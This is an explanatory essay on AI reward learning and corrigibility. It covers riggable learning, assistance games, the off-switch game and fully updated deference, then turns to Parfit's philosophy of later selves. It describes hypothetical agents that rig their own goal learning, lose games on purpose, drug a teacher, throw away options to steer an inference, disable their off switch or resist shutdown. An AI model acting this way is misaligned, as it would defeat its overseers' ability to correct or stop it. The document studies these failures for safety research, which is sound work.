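A child with the beliefs in the bottom row isn't learning anything. It chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask, so it asks its mother.

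The terms in the last column use E(h), the average reward function after a history h, where E(h) = P(banker | h) × R_banker + P(doctor | h) × R_doctor.

- Learning is *unriggable* if Σ P(h | policy) × E(h) is the same for every policy, both at the start and at every later point.
- Learning is *uninfluenceable* if P(R | h) = Σ P(R | world) × P(world | h) for every reward function R and every history h. This sum runs over the possible worlds, and P(R | world) doesn't depend on what the agent does.

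Under uninfluenceable learning, the right reward function depends on which world the agent is in, and the agent can only find out which world that is. Such learning is always unriggable, because an agent can't expect evidence to shift its beliefs in a direction it knows beforehand. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of an AI whose goal depends on a coin that has already been tossed. If the AI looks at the coin, it will become certain of one goal, but before it looks, each goal is 50 per cent likely. If it turns the coin to heads instead, it knows in advance which goal it will get.

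The middle row of the table is harder to classify. Suppose some fact settled the right career in every world, and consider the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", it becomes certain that banking is right. Since the child may be in this world, banking must be right there. By the same argument, if the child asks its father and hears "doctor", medicine must be right there. Both can't be true, so no such fact exists and the learning is influenceable.

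In a comment under Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests comparing the effects of the agent's choice to those of a treatment. Learning is uninfluenceable if the choice makes no difference in any individual case, and unriggable if the differences average to zero. A child in the middle row whose parents disagree determines its career by choosing which parent to ask, but it can't tell which parent leads to which career.

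A small change can make learning riggable. *rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that gives users access if they enter the right password. Even if the bot can ask for the password, it can't influence what it learns about a user. But if it can send any message, it can earn more reward by telling every user the password and then letting them in.

### Choosing to lose at chess

Even if an agent can't make either goal more likely, it may be able to match each goal with circumstances that make that goal easy to satisfy. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in chess. One reward function gives the agent a point if white wins, and the other gives it a point if black wins. The agent normally gets the reward function for its own side, but before the toss it may swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. It has a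 50 per cent chance of getting each reward function whether or not it swaps them, so the learning is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent gets a point when its own side loses. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the reward functions and plays to lose.

Rohin Shah gives a classroom version in the Alignment Newsletter. A student whose teacher sets her deadlines could persuade the teacher to give easy projects early deadlines and hard projects late ones. The mix of deadlines would stay the same, but she would have less trouble meeting them.

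Theorem 4 in the 2020 paper makes the two definitions look closer than these examples suggest. Every unriggable learning process has an uninfluenceable equivalent with the same probabilities for what the agent will observe and the same average reward function after every history. The equivalent may need a different set of possible worlds.

*why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains the theorem with a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career. Once the child chooses which parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. If the ghost is equally likely to favor either career, the child will hear "banker" half the time whichever parent it asks, just as in the middle row. But now the child has a fact to learn, which is the ghost's opinion.

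The chess agent also has an equivalent of this kind. Suppose the right reward function was fixed in advance, say a point if white wins, and the agent's action changes how the coin lands instead of changing its goal. The action then moves the agent from white to black, so it can get its point by losing. It can't influence its goal, yet it behaves exactly as before. Uninfluenceable learning therefore doesn't guarantee good behavior. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions apply to the learning process, not the resulting behavior.

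The two kinds of learning behave differently when the agent gets extra information. Suppose the child in the middle row finds its mother's diary and now thinks she is 90 per cent likely to say "banker", while its father's answer is still 50-50. Asking the mother now makes banking more likely, so the learning has become riggable. A ghost's diary would change the child's expectations of both parents equally, so the child still couldn't shift the expected answer by choosing which parent to ask. Real agents keep picking up information about the people who instruct them, so learning that is unriggable only because some probabilities happen to match is unlikely to stay that way for long.

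An agent with uninfluenceable learning may also learn the wrong fact. *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death and can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If it asks a guard at random and believes the answer, the learning is uninfluenceable, but the answer will be wrong half the time. If it is supposed to identify the honest guard first, it can manipulate the process. For example, an AI that finds death easier to provide could stop investigating just before it is certain which guard is honest, because the honest guard seems likely to say "cake".

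A comment under the post raises a more serious problem. If the reward function counts how much the human teacher smiles, and the agent can't change that function, the learning is unriggable. But the agent still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher, because unriggability protects the choice of a goal and not the people whose reactions are part of it.

### Paying to get the easier goal

Riggable learning can make an agent do something that is worse by every goal it might have. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", and that asking its mother now loses the child 1 point under both reward functions.

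| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score under the banker's reward function | 9 | 10 |
| Score under the doctor's reward function | 0 | 1 |
| Reward function the child ends up with | Banker's | Doctor's |
| Score the child expects | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father would earn the child one more point under either reward function. The child asks its mother anyway, because it compares the 9 points it would get as a banker with the 1 it would get as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. In Shah's example, the student would do best to start her project today no matter when it is due, but she spends the day persuading her teacher to postpone the deadline.

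An agent whose learning is unriggable never chooses a policy that is certain to score lower than another under every reward function. For each reward function, there is a threshold between the better policy's worst score and the worse policy's best score. Because the learning is unriggable, the average threshold is the same under both policies. The better policy's value is above this average and the worse policy's value is below it, so the agent won't choose the worse policy.

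Theorem 7 shows that a learning process is riggable if and only if the designers could replace its reward functions with others, leaving the structure of the learning unchanged, so that the agent's best policy would sacrifice reward with certainty. A riggable agent won't necessarily sacrifice reward under the functions it actually has. Without the penalty, for example, the child loses no reward by asking the mother. But a designer who tests one set of rewards and sees no problem can't assume that the same process would be safe with another.

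### The child on a board

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the child on a board of four squares by three.

| | Money | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father | Child | | Mother |
| | Stethoscope | | |

The child moves one square at a time and asks a parent by walking onto the parent's square. The first parent it asks determines its reward function. Until then, the banker and doctor functions each have a weight of one half. Taking the money earns a banker 10, and taking the stethoscope earns a doctor 1. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, and the game ends when the child takes either object or walks into a wall.

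Armstrong and colleagues trained two versions of the child with Q-learning, 1,000 times for each set of beliefs. The standard child scores a game by the reward function it ends up with. The counterfactual child scores it by the answer its mother would give, whether or not it asks her. The researchers also used that answer to measure how well each child really did.

| What the parents will say, as the child believes | What the standard child does | Score it expects | Its true score | Counterfactual child's score |
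|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer from both, either one equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

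The child in the top row already knows what its mother will say, but its reward function doesn't change until it hears her say it. It therefore walks to her square and back, using five moves where the counterfactual child needs one.

In the second row, the child knows that either parent would say "doctor". If it asked its father and then took the stethoscope, it would score 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it doesn't ask, the money still counts for half of 10, so taking it seems to be worth 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. So the child avoids a question whose answer it already knows, like the agent in *Cake, or death!* that could predict what its programmer would say. Good's theorem doesn't cover either agent, and the reason is the same for both.

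In the third row, the child asks its father only because he is nearer. The parents disagree half the time, and the child then follows the wrong advice and scores −0.3. It scores 9.7 when both say "banker" and 0.7 when both say "doctor", so its average is 2.45. It would have averaged 4.9 by asking nobody and taking the money at once, scoring 9.9 when the mother favored banking and −0.1 when she didn't.

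An agent that judged everything by a fixed 50-50 estimate would value the money at 5 and the stethoscope at 0.5, so it would always take the money without asking. Scored by the mother's answer, it gets 9.9, −0.1, 4.9 and 4.9 in the four rows, so it matches or beats the standard child in every row except the last, where the learning is uninfluenceable. This result depends heavily on the payoffs, because a child who should have been a doctor gives up only one point by taking the money. Still, judging an agent's plans by the goals it will have later doesn't by itself make the agent more willing to be corrected.

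### What the parent would have said

The counterfactual child follows a remedy that works for any learning rule. The designers pick a fixed policy, and the agent maximizes the reward function that it would have learned by following that policy. In each possible world, the probability that a reward function R is right becomes:

P(R | world) = Σ P(h | fixed policy, world) × P(R | h)

This depends on the world and the fixed policy, but not on what the agent actually does, so the learning is uninfluenceable. On the board, the fixed policy is to go east three times, which takes the child to its mother and then into the wall. If the child can predict her answer, it can act on it straight away.

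Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions that people might give a new agent about a reward function in an envelope. If people tell the agent to maximize the reward function that somebody wrote there an hour ago, the answer is already fixed and the agent has to find it out. If they tell it to maximize the one that will be there in an hour, it can write its own. They can also tell it to maximize the one that would have been there in an hour if they had never turned it on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

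The same paper gives an algebraic method for making any learning process unriggable. The method adjusts the reward functions so that no action shifts their average, but it can leave the agent with a strange goal, such as one and a half times one reward function minus half of another.

Everitt and colleagues analyze the counterfactual design under the same three assumptions they use for the TI-considering agent. They claim (Claim 5) that such an agent may have only one reason to influence its actual reward function, which is to make it a better guide to the reward function it would have had under the fixed policy. In their game with the rocks and the diamond, the fixed policy could be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user corrects the settings can predict that the settings would end up favoring the diamond under that policy, so it collects the diamond.

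The counterfactual agent would go for the diamond wherever the user stood, because the correction counts even if it never takes place, whereas the TI-ignoring agent accepted the correction only if the user stood in its way. But Claim 5 is weaker than the guarantee for TI-ignoring agents, because a counterfactual agent still has a reason to seek information about what the user would have done.

The remedy also requires the designers to decide a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. On the board, the mother's answer is right only because the fixed policy leads to her square. A policy that led west would have made the father's answer right, so the designers chose whose opinion would count when they chose the policy. Outside a game, they would also have to define "asking" and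 "parent" precisely enough for a machine.

The counterfactual agent must be good at predicting events that never happen. Everitt and colleagues think it can learn to do this if whatever determines the reward function works in the same stable way in the real and imagined worlds. Its designers can avoid specifying how the user's words and actions reflect the user's goal, whereas an agent that tries to infer that goal directly needs such a specification. Both designs can require a lot of computation.

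The most troubling drawback is that the agent may ignore a real correction because the user wouldn't have made it under the fixed policy. Suppose the user sees the agent scratch the floor while pushing the diamond into the goal area, and complains. If the fixed policy is to stand beside the user all day, following it would have left no scratches to complain about, so the agent disregards the complaint. People often discover what they want from a machine by seeing what it does wrong, and a fixed policy chosen to have as little influence as possible will prompt few of these discoveries. The counterfactual agent can't rig its learning, but like an agent with a frozen goal, it may keep making a mistake after somebody has pointed it out.

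Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to change later. Shah instead suggests training a robot's actions and its rule for drawing conclusions together. He imagines a robot whose designers tell it to infer that Alice likes whichever fruit she eats. She prefers apples to bananas, and apples are also easier for the robot to grasp. The robot learns to throw the bananas away, so that she has to eat an apple and it can conclude that she likes apples. The conclusion is true, but the robot would have reached it whatever she liked. Shah thinks this happens because training improves the robot's actions but doesn't change the rule, so the robot learns to exploit the rule.

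## A robot that treats its user's goal as a fixed unknown

Shah's robot threw the bananas away because its designers had told it to infer that Alice likes whatever she eats. If the robot instead treated her taste as a fact it couldn't change, and her behavior as evidence about that fact, removing the bananas would teach it nothing, since Alice would have to eat an apple whichever fruit she preferred. Everitt and colleagues call this approach *direct learning*. The robot pursues the user's actual goal, assumes that this goal stays the same, and learns what it is from what the user says and does.

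Direct learning is uninfluenceable, like the counterfactual child's learning, but the designers don't have to choose a fixed policy. They do have to specify how likely each possible goal is at the start, and how likely a user with each goal is to say or do various things.

### One reward for two players

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the best-known version of direct learning. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would make a person's observed behavior optimal. A robot that adopted this reward function as its own might watch people in the morning and then seek coffee for itself. In the cooperative version, the robot always tries to earn reward for the person.

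The model is a game with two players. It starts with a random draw of a value θ, which describes the user's goal and stays fixed. The user knows θ, but the robot knows only how likely each value was. Both players then act and receive the same reward, R(state, user's action, robot's action; θ). Researchers now usually call such games *assistance games*.

Because the user and the robot share the same reward, the user has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The user makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. A user who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude only that θ is below 0.5, and it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the user makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth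 50. The user's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

### Whether to leave the off switch alone

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use the same idea to ask when a robot would let its user switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the user to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The user knows which value is correct, but makes the wrong decision with probability ε.

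| Robot's choice | Value if the user is reliable | Value if the user errs at rate ε |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Let the user decide | 6 | 6 − 10ε |

A reliable user allows the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. An unreliable user sometimes blocks a good action, which lowers this value by 6ε, and sometimes allows a bad one, which lowers it by another 4ε. Waiting is still better than acting if ε is below 0.4. In general, a robot that gives the action a probability p of being good should wait if ε is less than 1 − p, that is, if the user is less likely to be wrong than the robot.

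With a reliable user, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because free information never lowers the value of a choice. But the off-switch paper warns against giving every user a switch. A car driving a toddler to preschool has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler would often press the switch for no good reason.

The paper also gives a formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Waiting is better than the best alternative by

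σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(override)

The slope is how quickly the user's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and P(override) is the chance that the user goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and the user's decision depends strongly on what the action is worth. The second term is what the robot would lose if overrides came at random.

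None of this requires a frozen estimate. A robot with a frozen estimate would value the action at 2 even in futures where a reliable user had stopped it. It would expect the user to allow the action 60 per cent of the time, so waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 it expects from acting at once, and it would not wait. The direct learner values the action at 10 in futures where a reliable user allows it. It will later hold different beliefs but pursue the same goal, so it has no reason to protect its present beliefs from correction and no time inconsistency to consider or ignore.

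### The incentive that remains

Everitt and colleagues make much the same three assumptions about the data the user provides as they made about the TI-considering agent's reward function. In Claim 4 of their 2021 paper, they state that under these assumptions, the only instrumental goal a direct learner can have for the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function.

In the game with the rocks and the diamond, a direct learner that knows it can trust the user goes to the user as soon as possible and then pursues the right goal. It doesn't flip the switches, because it would learn nothing about what the user wants by doing so. If the user stood in the corner, the direct learner would make the detour that the TI-ignoring agent didn't make, as long as it was unsure enough about the goal for the answer to be worth the delay.

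Claim 4 doesn't limit how the robot gets its information, so it doesn't rule out forceful interrogation. The robot could also do milder harm through a small mistake about the user's comfort. In the off-switch example, a reliable answer raises the robot's expected score from 2 to 6. Suppose the robot has to wake the user to get that answer, which does 5 points of harm, but it estimates the harm at 1. It will wake the user, expecting a net gain of 3, when the real result is a net loss of 1. If it estimated the harm at more than 4, it would act without asking.

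### When the robot has the wrong model

The robot never observes the user's true goal or the true reward, so it can't check its reading of the user against them. If the designers got that reading wrong, more data may not help.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single wrong sign can do this. A robot chooses between an action worth 1 and a gamble worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the gamble pays either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, so that robot thinks the gamble pays 2 or 54. It takes the gamble whatever the user orders, because it thinks the gamble is better for either value of θ. If the user orders it to shut down, it can only explain the order as a mistake by the user. The 5 per cent of cases that end in a loss of 50 lower the average by 2.5, and no case brings more than 2,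 so the user loses on average. The robot's uncertainty about θ doesn't help, because the error is in a part of the model that the robot treats as certain.

If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the user can order the safe action and then a shutdown. The user then gets 1 from the working robots and 0 from the faulty ones, or 0.9 on average. This approach fails if a faulty robot can avoid the place where the order would reach it. Carey argues for seeking designs whose obedience depends on something like one small, verified module, so that the rest of the model need not be perfect.

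A robot's model can also be wrong because it leaves something out. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated robots that receive orders from an imperfect user and estimate from them what the user wants. With a correct model, such a robot does better than one that always obeys. If the model lacks features that the user cares about, the robot obeys less than it should and may do worse than one that always obeys. Adding irrelevant features makes the robot more obedient and does much less harm. For example, a driver whose passenger is carsick might order a car to take a straighter road that is slower and uses more fuel. If the car's model covers only time and fuel, no preference it can represent would explain the order, so the car concludes that the driver has made a mistake.

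Milli and colleagues propose a test for this. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often it would have obeyed anyway, based only on what each order by itself suggests about the user's preferences. If it would have disobeyed a substantial share of them, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. In their simulations, this helped robots whose models were missing features and did not harm the others. Carey objects that a robot protected against some kinds of model error will still resist correction if its model is wrong in another way.

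Designers may also be wrong about how competent people are. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that couldn't see the plans to help people build houses in the game Minecraft. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In five minutes, simulated builders that simply maximized reward finished at least 96 per cent of a house, while real people finished 42 per cent. The researchers predicted people's actions better by combining planning with recordings of five people at work.

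The assistant reduced the number of actions a simulated builder needed from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for a human expert. When it built walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the rest. This is good evidence that direct learning can work with a huge number of goals and that such an assistant accepts correction. However, the game was a favorable test because every player had a fixed plan that the model could represent.

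Even in a tiny game, a robot can misread its user so badly that correction becomes impossible. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot and a user who take turns placing four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The user wants either a squat shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assumes that the user chooses moves as if building alone. It therefore expects a user who wants the squat shape to place the next block at the side, and one who wants the tall shape to be equally likely to place it at the side or on top. If the robot gave the squat shape a probability of b, seeing the user place a block at the side raises this to 2b/(1 + b).

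If b starts at 20 per cent, it rises to only 33 per cent, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the user had put a block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side and completed the same shape. A robot that starts more than two-thirds sure that the user wants the tall shape will build it whatever the user does.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is to have the robot assume that the user chooses moves partly to inform it. A user who wanted the tall shape would put the next block on top, since that is the clearest signal, so the robot infers that a block at the side means the squat shape. They prove that this reasoning leads to the best possible result if each goal has its own signal and signaling has no downside. The robot can still misread a user who wants the tall shape but places the side block first without thinking about the robot. That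 user can learn the convention, but the first robot would have built the same shape whatever the user learned.

### When the robot has learned enough

In the off-switch example, the robot defers to a user who is less likely to be wrong than it is. This standard gets harder to meet as the robot learns. A robot that is 60 per cent sure of its action defers to anyone who errs less than 40 per cent of the time, but one that is 99 per cent sure requires an error rate below 1 per cent. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that a robot with an imperfectly rational user will leave its switch alone only if the robot is uncertain.

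The robot may disable the switch even before it has learned the user's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the robot in their game can get information only from the user's decision. Suppose the user errs 10 per cent of the time, so that deferring is worth 5. If the robot could instead disable the switch, study the user's old letters and then choose correctly 95 per cent of the time, that would be worth 5.5. The robot would therefore disable the switch while still only 60 per cent sure.

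This is the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as MIRI's objection to the research program of CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The article describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color but isn't sure which color that is. People could correct its belief about the color, but if all the goals it considers possible involve paperclips, no evidence will make it give up paperclips.

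Designers can't easily keep such a robot uncertain. It defers because the user's behavior reveals the goal, but it can also learn the goal from that behavior and stop deferring. If designers made the behavior seem uninformative, the robot would have no reason to defer. They could exaggerate its uncertainty, but the off-switch paper finds that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

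One reply is that a robot with a good model is right to stop deferring. If it is correctly 99 per cent sure and the user errs 10 per cent of the time, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting only 8.9, so the user is better off without a say. On this view, the real problem is a wrong model, and fully updated deference is not a further problem. The reply is sound for a robot that gave the true goal some probability and reads its user correctly. But people want an off switch mainly in case the robot's model is wrong, and a robot with a wrong model may be just as sure of itself. It could also take a robot a long time to learn enough to stop deferring, which would give researchers time to improve its model but wouldn't remove the need for a switch that works whatever the robot believes.

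A robot may also have reason to bypass a perfectly rational user because it knows something the user doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code works with.

| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
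|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the user should say yes only on version 2, for an average of 1. The pair do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant asks only about version 2 code and runs version 1 code without asking, where the worst result is −1. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision and the average would be 2. But Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can make an assistant defer less than it would with no communication.

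### A user who changes

A robot that uses direct learning assumes that θ stays fixed, so it treats a real change of mind as a run of mistakes. Suppose the robot assumes that 90 per cent of its user's requests are for the drink they prefer. Each request for coffee multiplies the odds that the user prefers coffee by 9, and each request for tea divides them by 9. If the user asks for coffee twenty times and then switches permanently to tea, the robot needs twenty requests for tea before it considers the two preferences equally likely.

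A designer can let the user's goal vary. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient learning methods for a game with many rounds, in which the user's private goal can differ between rounds. But *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that assistance games assume a person has a utility function and leave uncertain only which one it is. It adds that an inferred reward function may stop applying once the AI system has changed the person's surroundings.

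## A young nobleman who binds his older self

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse consent if he ever changes his mind, and he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist if he loses his ideals. She would then be disregarding his change of mind, as the robot at first disregarded its user's switch from coffee to tea.

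By middle age the nobleman has lost his ideals. He asks his wife to revoke the document and tells her that he releases her from her promise.

Most people think that a person can waive any promise made to them. Parfit gives the analogy of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order not to. If he then orders a retreat, they should obey. People make an exception when something clouds a person's judgment, as with a smoker who begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to keep from him, or Odysseus, tied to the mast while the Sirens sang. But the middle-aged Russian is of sound mind. He also differs from the consumer who precommits against a passing temptation, because his new values will last and he is ready to defend them.

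Parfit suggests that the wife may still feel bound because she made her promise to the young man, and her husband is now only that man's later self. She is like someone who promised a friend, now dead, to help his children. In Parfit's view, a person's identity over time consists of connections such as memory, intention and character, which can vary in strength. It can therefore be more accurate to divide a life into successive selves, as historians divide Russia's past into the Empire and the Soviet Union.

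The case first appeared in a paper by Parfit (1973), *Later selves and moral principles*, where the young man asks his wife to regard the man he may become "only as his later self". In the book, the phrase is "only as his corrupted later self". "Corrupted" is the young man's judgment of a change that hasn't happened yet, and his plan depends on that judgment being right.

Treating the older man as a different self doesn't settle whether the young nobleman should make the plan. He may be giving away a stranger's inheritance if the older man is somebody else, and he needs a reason to overrule himself if they are the same person. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the case is more complex than Parfit allows, and that Parfit's world might be far more difficult to live in. Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes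 a person identical to their later self, but thinks there are practical reasons to regard the two as one agent, since they have to share a body and most projects worth starting take years to finish. The young man can use a document to overrule his older self on one matter, but he will need that man's cooperation for nearly everything else he wants to do.

### Whether only present values count

The argument for binding is that the young man can act only on his present values. If he believes that the peasants have a right to the land, he believes that they will still have that right when he is fifty and denies it. Although he can admit that he may lose this belief, he can't say that it is true and that he doesn't hold it.

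This fits what Parfit calls the *present-aim theory*, under which what a person has most reason to do depends on that person's aims at the time of acting. It has three versions:

- In the instrumental version, people have most reason to do whatever best fulfils their present desires.
- In the deliberative version, what counts is what they would want now if they knew the relevant facts, were thinking clearly and were free from distorting influences.
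- In the critical version, which Parfit prefers, some desires are open to rational criticism even if they rest on no false belief, and others may be required.

To defend the critical version, Parfit imagines a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He knows all the facts, so the instrumental version gives no grounds for criticizing him, but the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse pain.

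A person's present aims can concern the future. The young Russian's aim concerns people who will farm the land long after he has stopped caring about them. Somebody in agony might have to choose between enduring it for one more minute, after which it would end for ever, and pressing a button that stops it now but brings it back within minutes, to last for fifty years. A person who cared only about the present moment would press the button, but the present-aim theory recommends pressing it only to somebody who, on the whole, wants to.

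The rival view is *temporally neutral prudence*, which requires people to give equal weight to all parts of their lives. In an example Parfit takes from Thomas Nagel, a young man values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If he treats both sets of values as mere preferences, he should keep a respectable life possible, which may mean not signing a petition that could embarrass him later. He may give his later values less weight if he isn't sure he will acquire them, but not because he thinks them contemptible. Parfit considers this neutrality irrational when the values are convictions about what is worth wanting.

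Past desires are also a problem for prudence. Parfit imagines that he has worked and paid for fifty years to save Venice and has then lost interest in the city. If every desire in his life counts equally, he may have to keep paying for something he no longer wants and never will again. Few people would accept this, but it is hard to justify letting him ignore past desires while requiring him to count future ones. The Russian's case shows the difference if he is twenty-five when he signs and fifty when he asks for the land back.

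| Which of his values count | At twenty-five | At fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Present values | Give the land away | Try to keep it |
| Present and future values | Weigh both sets | Try to keep it |
| Past, present and future values | Weigh both sets | Weigh both sets |

A defender of prudence might say that the older man can ignore his youthful socialist ideals because he has rejected them. By the same reasoning, the young man can ignore the landowner's values, which he already rejects.

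Nagel defended a more thorough neutrality in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He argued that reasons don't depend on dates, so if there will be a reason for something, there is a reason to promote it now. MacIntosh's *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (2001) contrasts this with David Hume's view that an act is rational because of the agent's desires, which vary between people and over a lifetime. At the time, Nagel also held that reasons are the same for everybody. Parfit uses this to pose a dilemma for prudence. If a reason can hold for one person and not for another, it can presumably hold at one time and not at another. If reasons can't vary in either way, people should care equally about everyone's future, not only their own.

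But timeless reasons don't imply that the young man should keep the land. If the peasants have a right to it, they have that right at every date, and binding his older self protects it. The older man can believe just as firmly in timeless reasons and think the gift was always a mistake. Nagel himself was unsure what prudence required of people who expect to adopt principles they now find pernicious. His argument works better for changes of taste, such as a future liking for quiet evenings. The choice between conflicting convictions depends on which of the two men is more likely to be right.

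The older man has had more time to learn, but judgment can get worse with age. Parfit says that many poets make worse and worse choices in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*. The young man might compromise between his present and future views because it seems arrogant to assume that his present ones are right. But if he ought to doubt himself, he has as much reason to listen to any other thoughtful and well-informed person as to the man he will be in twenty-five years.

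Parfit also considers someone who expects to grow wiser. If she can predict a particular change of mind, she has in effect already changed her mind, because she now thinks the later view is better justified.

### Trusting a later belief

For beliefs, philosophers have turned this thought into an exact rule. Van Fraassen (1995) defends a general form of it, having first proposed it in *Belief and the Will* under the name *Reflection*. Let P_now and P_later be a person's probabilities now and at some later time. For any claim A, the original rule is:

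P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r

A person should now give a claim A a probability of r, on the supposition that she will later give it that probability. Suppose a woman is waiting for the result of a medical test, and thinks it equally likely to leave her 90 per cent or 30 per cent confident that she is healthy. Her confidence today should be the average, 60 per cent.

The first argument for the rule was a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that somebody accepts as fair but is certain to lose money on overall. Suppose a man thinks that if he is 90 per cent confident of rain tomorrow morning, the real chance will be only 60 per cent. He also thinks he is as likely as not to be that confident. A bookmaker can then take his money in three steps:

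1. Today, the bookmaker pays him 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. They agree to cancel the sale unless he is 90 per cent confident in the morning.
2. Today, the bookmaker also sells him a ticket for 10 cents that pays 20 cents if he is 90 per cent confident in the morning.
3. If he is, the bookmaker sells him back the rain ticket for 90 cents, which now seems a fair price to him.

If he becomes that confident, he loses 30 cents on the rain ticket and gains 10 cents on the other, for a net loss of 20 cents. If he doesn't, he loses 10 cents.

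But a bookmaker could do the same to somebody with excellent reasons to distrust her later beliefs. The philosopher David Christensen gave the example of a drug that makes people confident that they can fly. A woman who has just taken it may expect to be almost certain in an hour that she can fly, but she shouldn't believe it now. Forgetting causes a similar problem without any faulty reasoning. In William Talbott's example, somebody eating spaghetti for dinner is certain of what she is eating. In a year she will have forgotten, and if she has spaghetti one night in ten, she will give a probability of 10 per cent to having eaten it that night. She shouldn't lower her confidence to 10 per cent while she is eating it.

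Van Fraassen notes that his critics' examples mostly resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw a period in which his mind would not work properly. His 1995 reply doesn't rely on Dutch books. *Reflections on reflection* (1994) argues that the rule is less strange when properly interpreted, and leaves open whether Christensen's examples refute it. It also explains that for van Fraassen, people who state how confident they are take on a commitment as well as describing themselves. On this view, the young Russian who proclaims his ideals and predicts that he will drop them is a little like a man who makes a promise and adds that he will probably break it.

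In 2009 R. A. Briggs proposed a qualified version, under which people should follow Reflection only if they are certain that they will update by conditionalization on true evidence. The woman who took the drug can't be certain of this, and the diner expects to lose evidence that she has now. Briggs argued that some Dutch books reveal a person's doubts about her own later judgment instead of a contradiction in her beliefs, and added a rule that corrects for expected distortion when people are less than certain. Suppose a woman thinks that if she is 90 per cent confident of a claim tomorrow, there is a 20 per cent chance that a drug will have caused her confidence. If the drug did cause it, she thinks the claim has only a 30 per cent chance of being true. On the supposition that she will be 90 per cent confident tomorrow, she should now be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78 per cent, confident of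 the claim.

### Learning and corruption

A similar rule for values would be to defer to a later view if it comes from a process one now trusts. Such a change would count as learning, while a change caused by something one now regards as a distortion would count as corruption. The young Russian might accept in advance a change of mind that came from seeing what happened on other estates after their owners gave them away, but he would reject one that came from getting used to good dinners.

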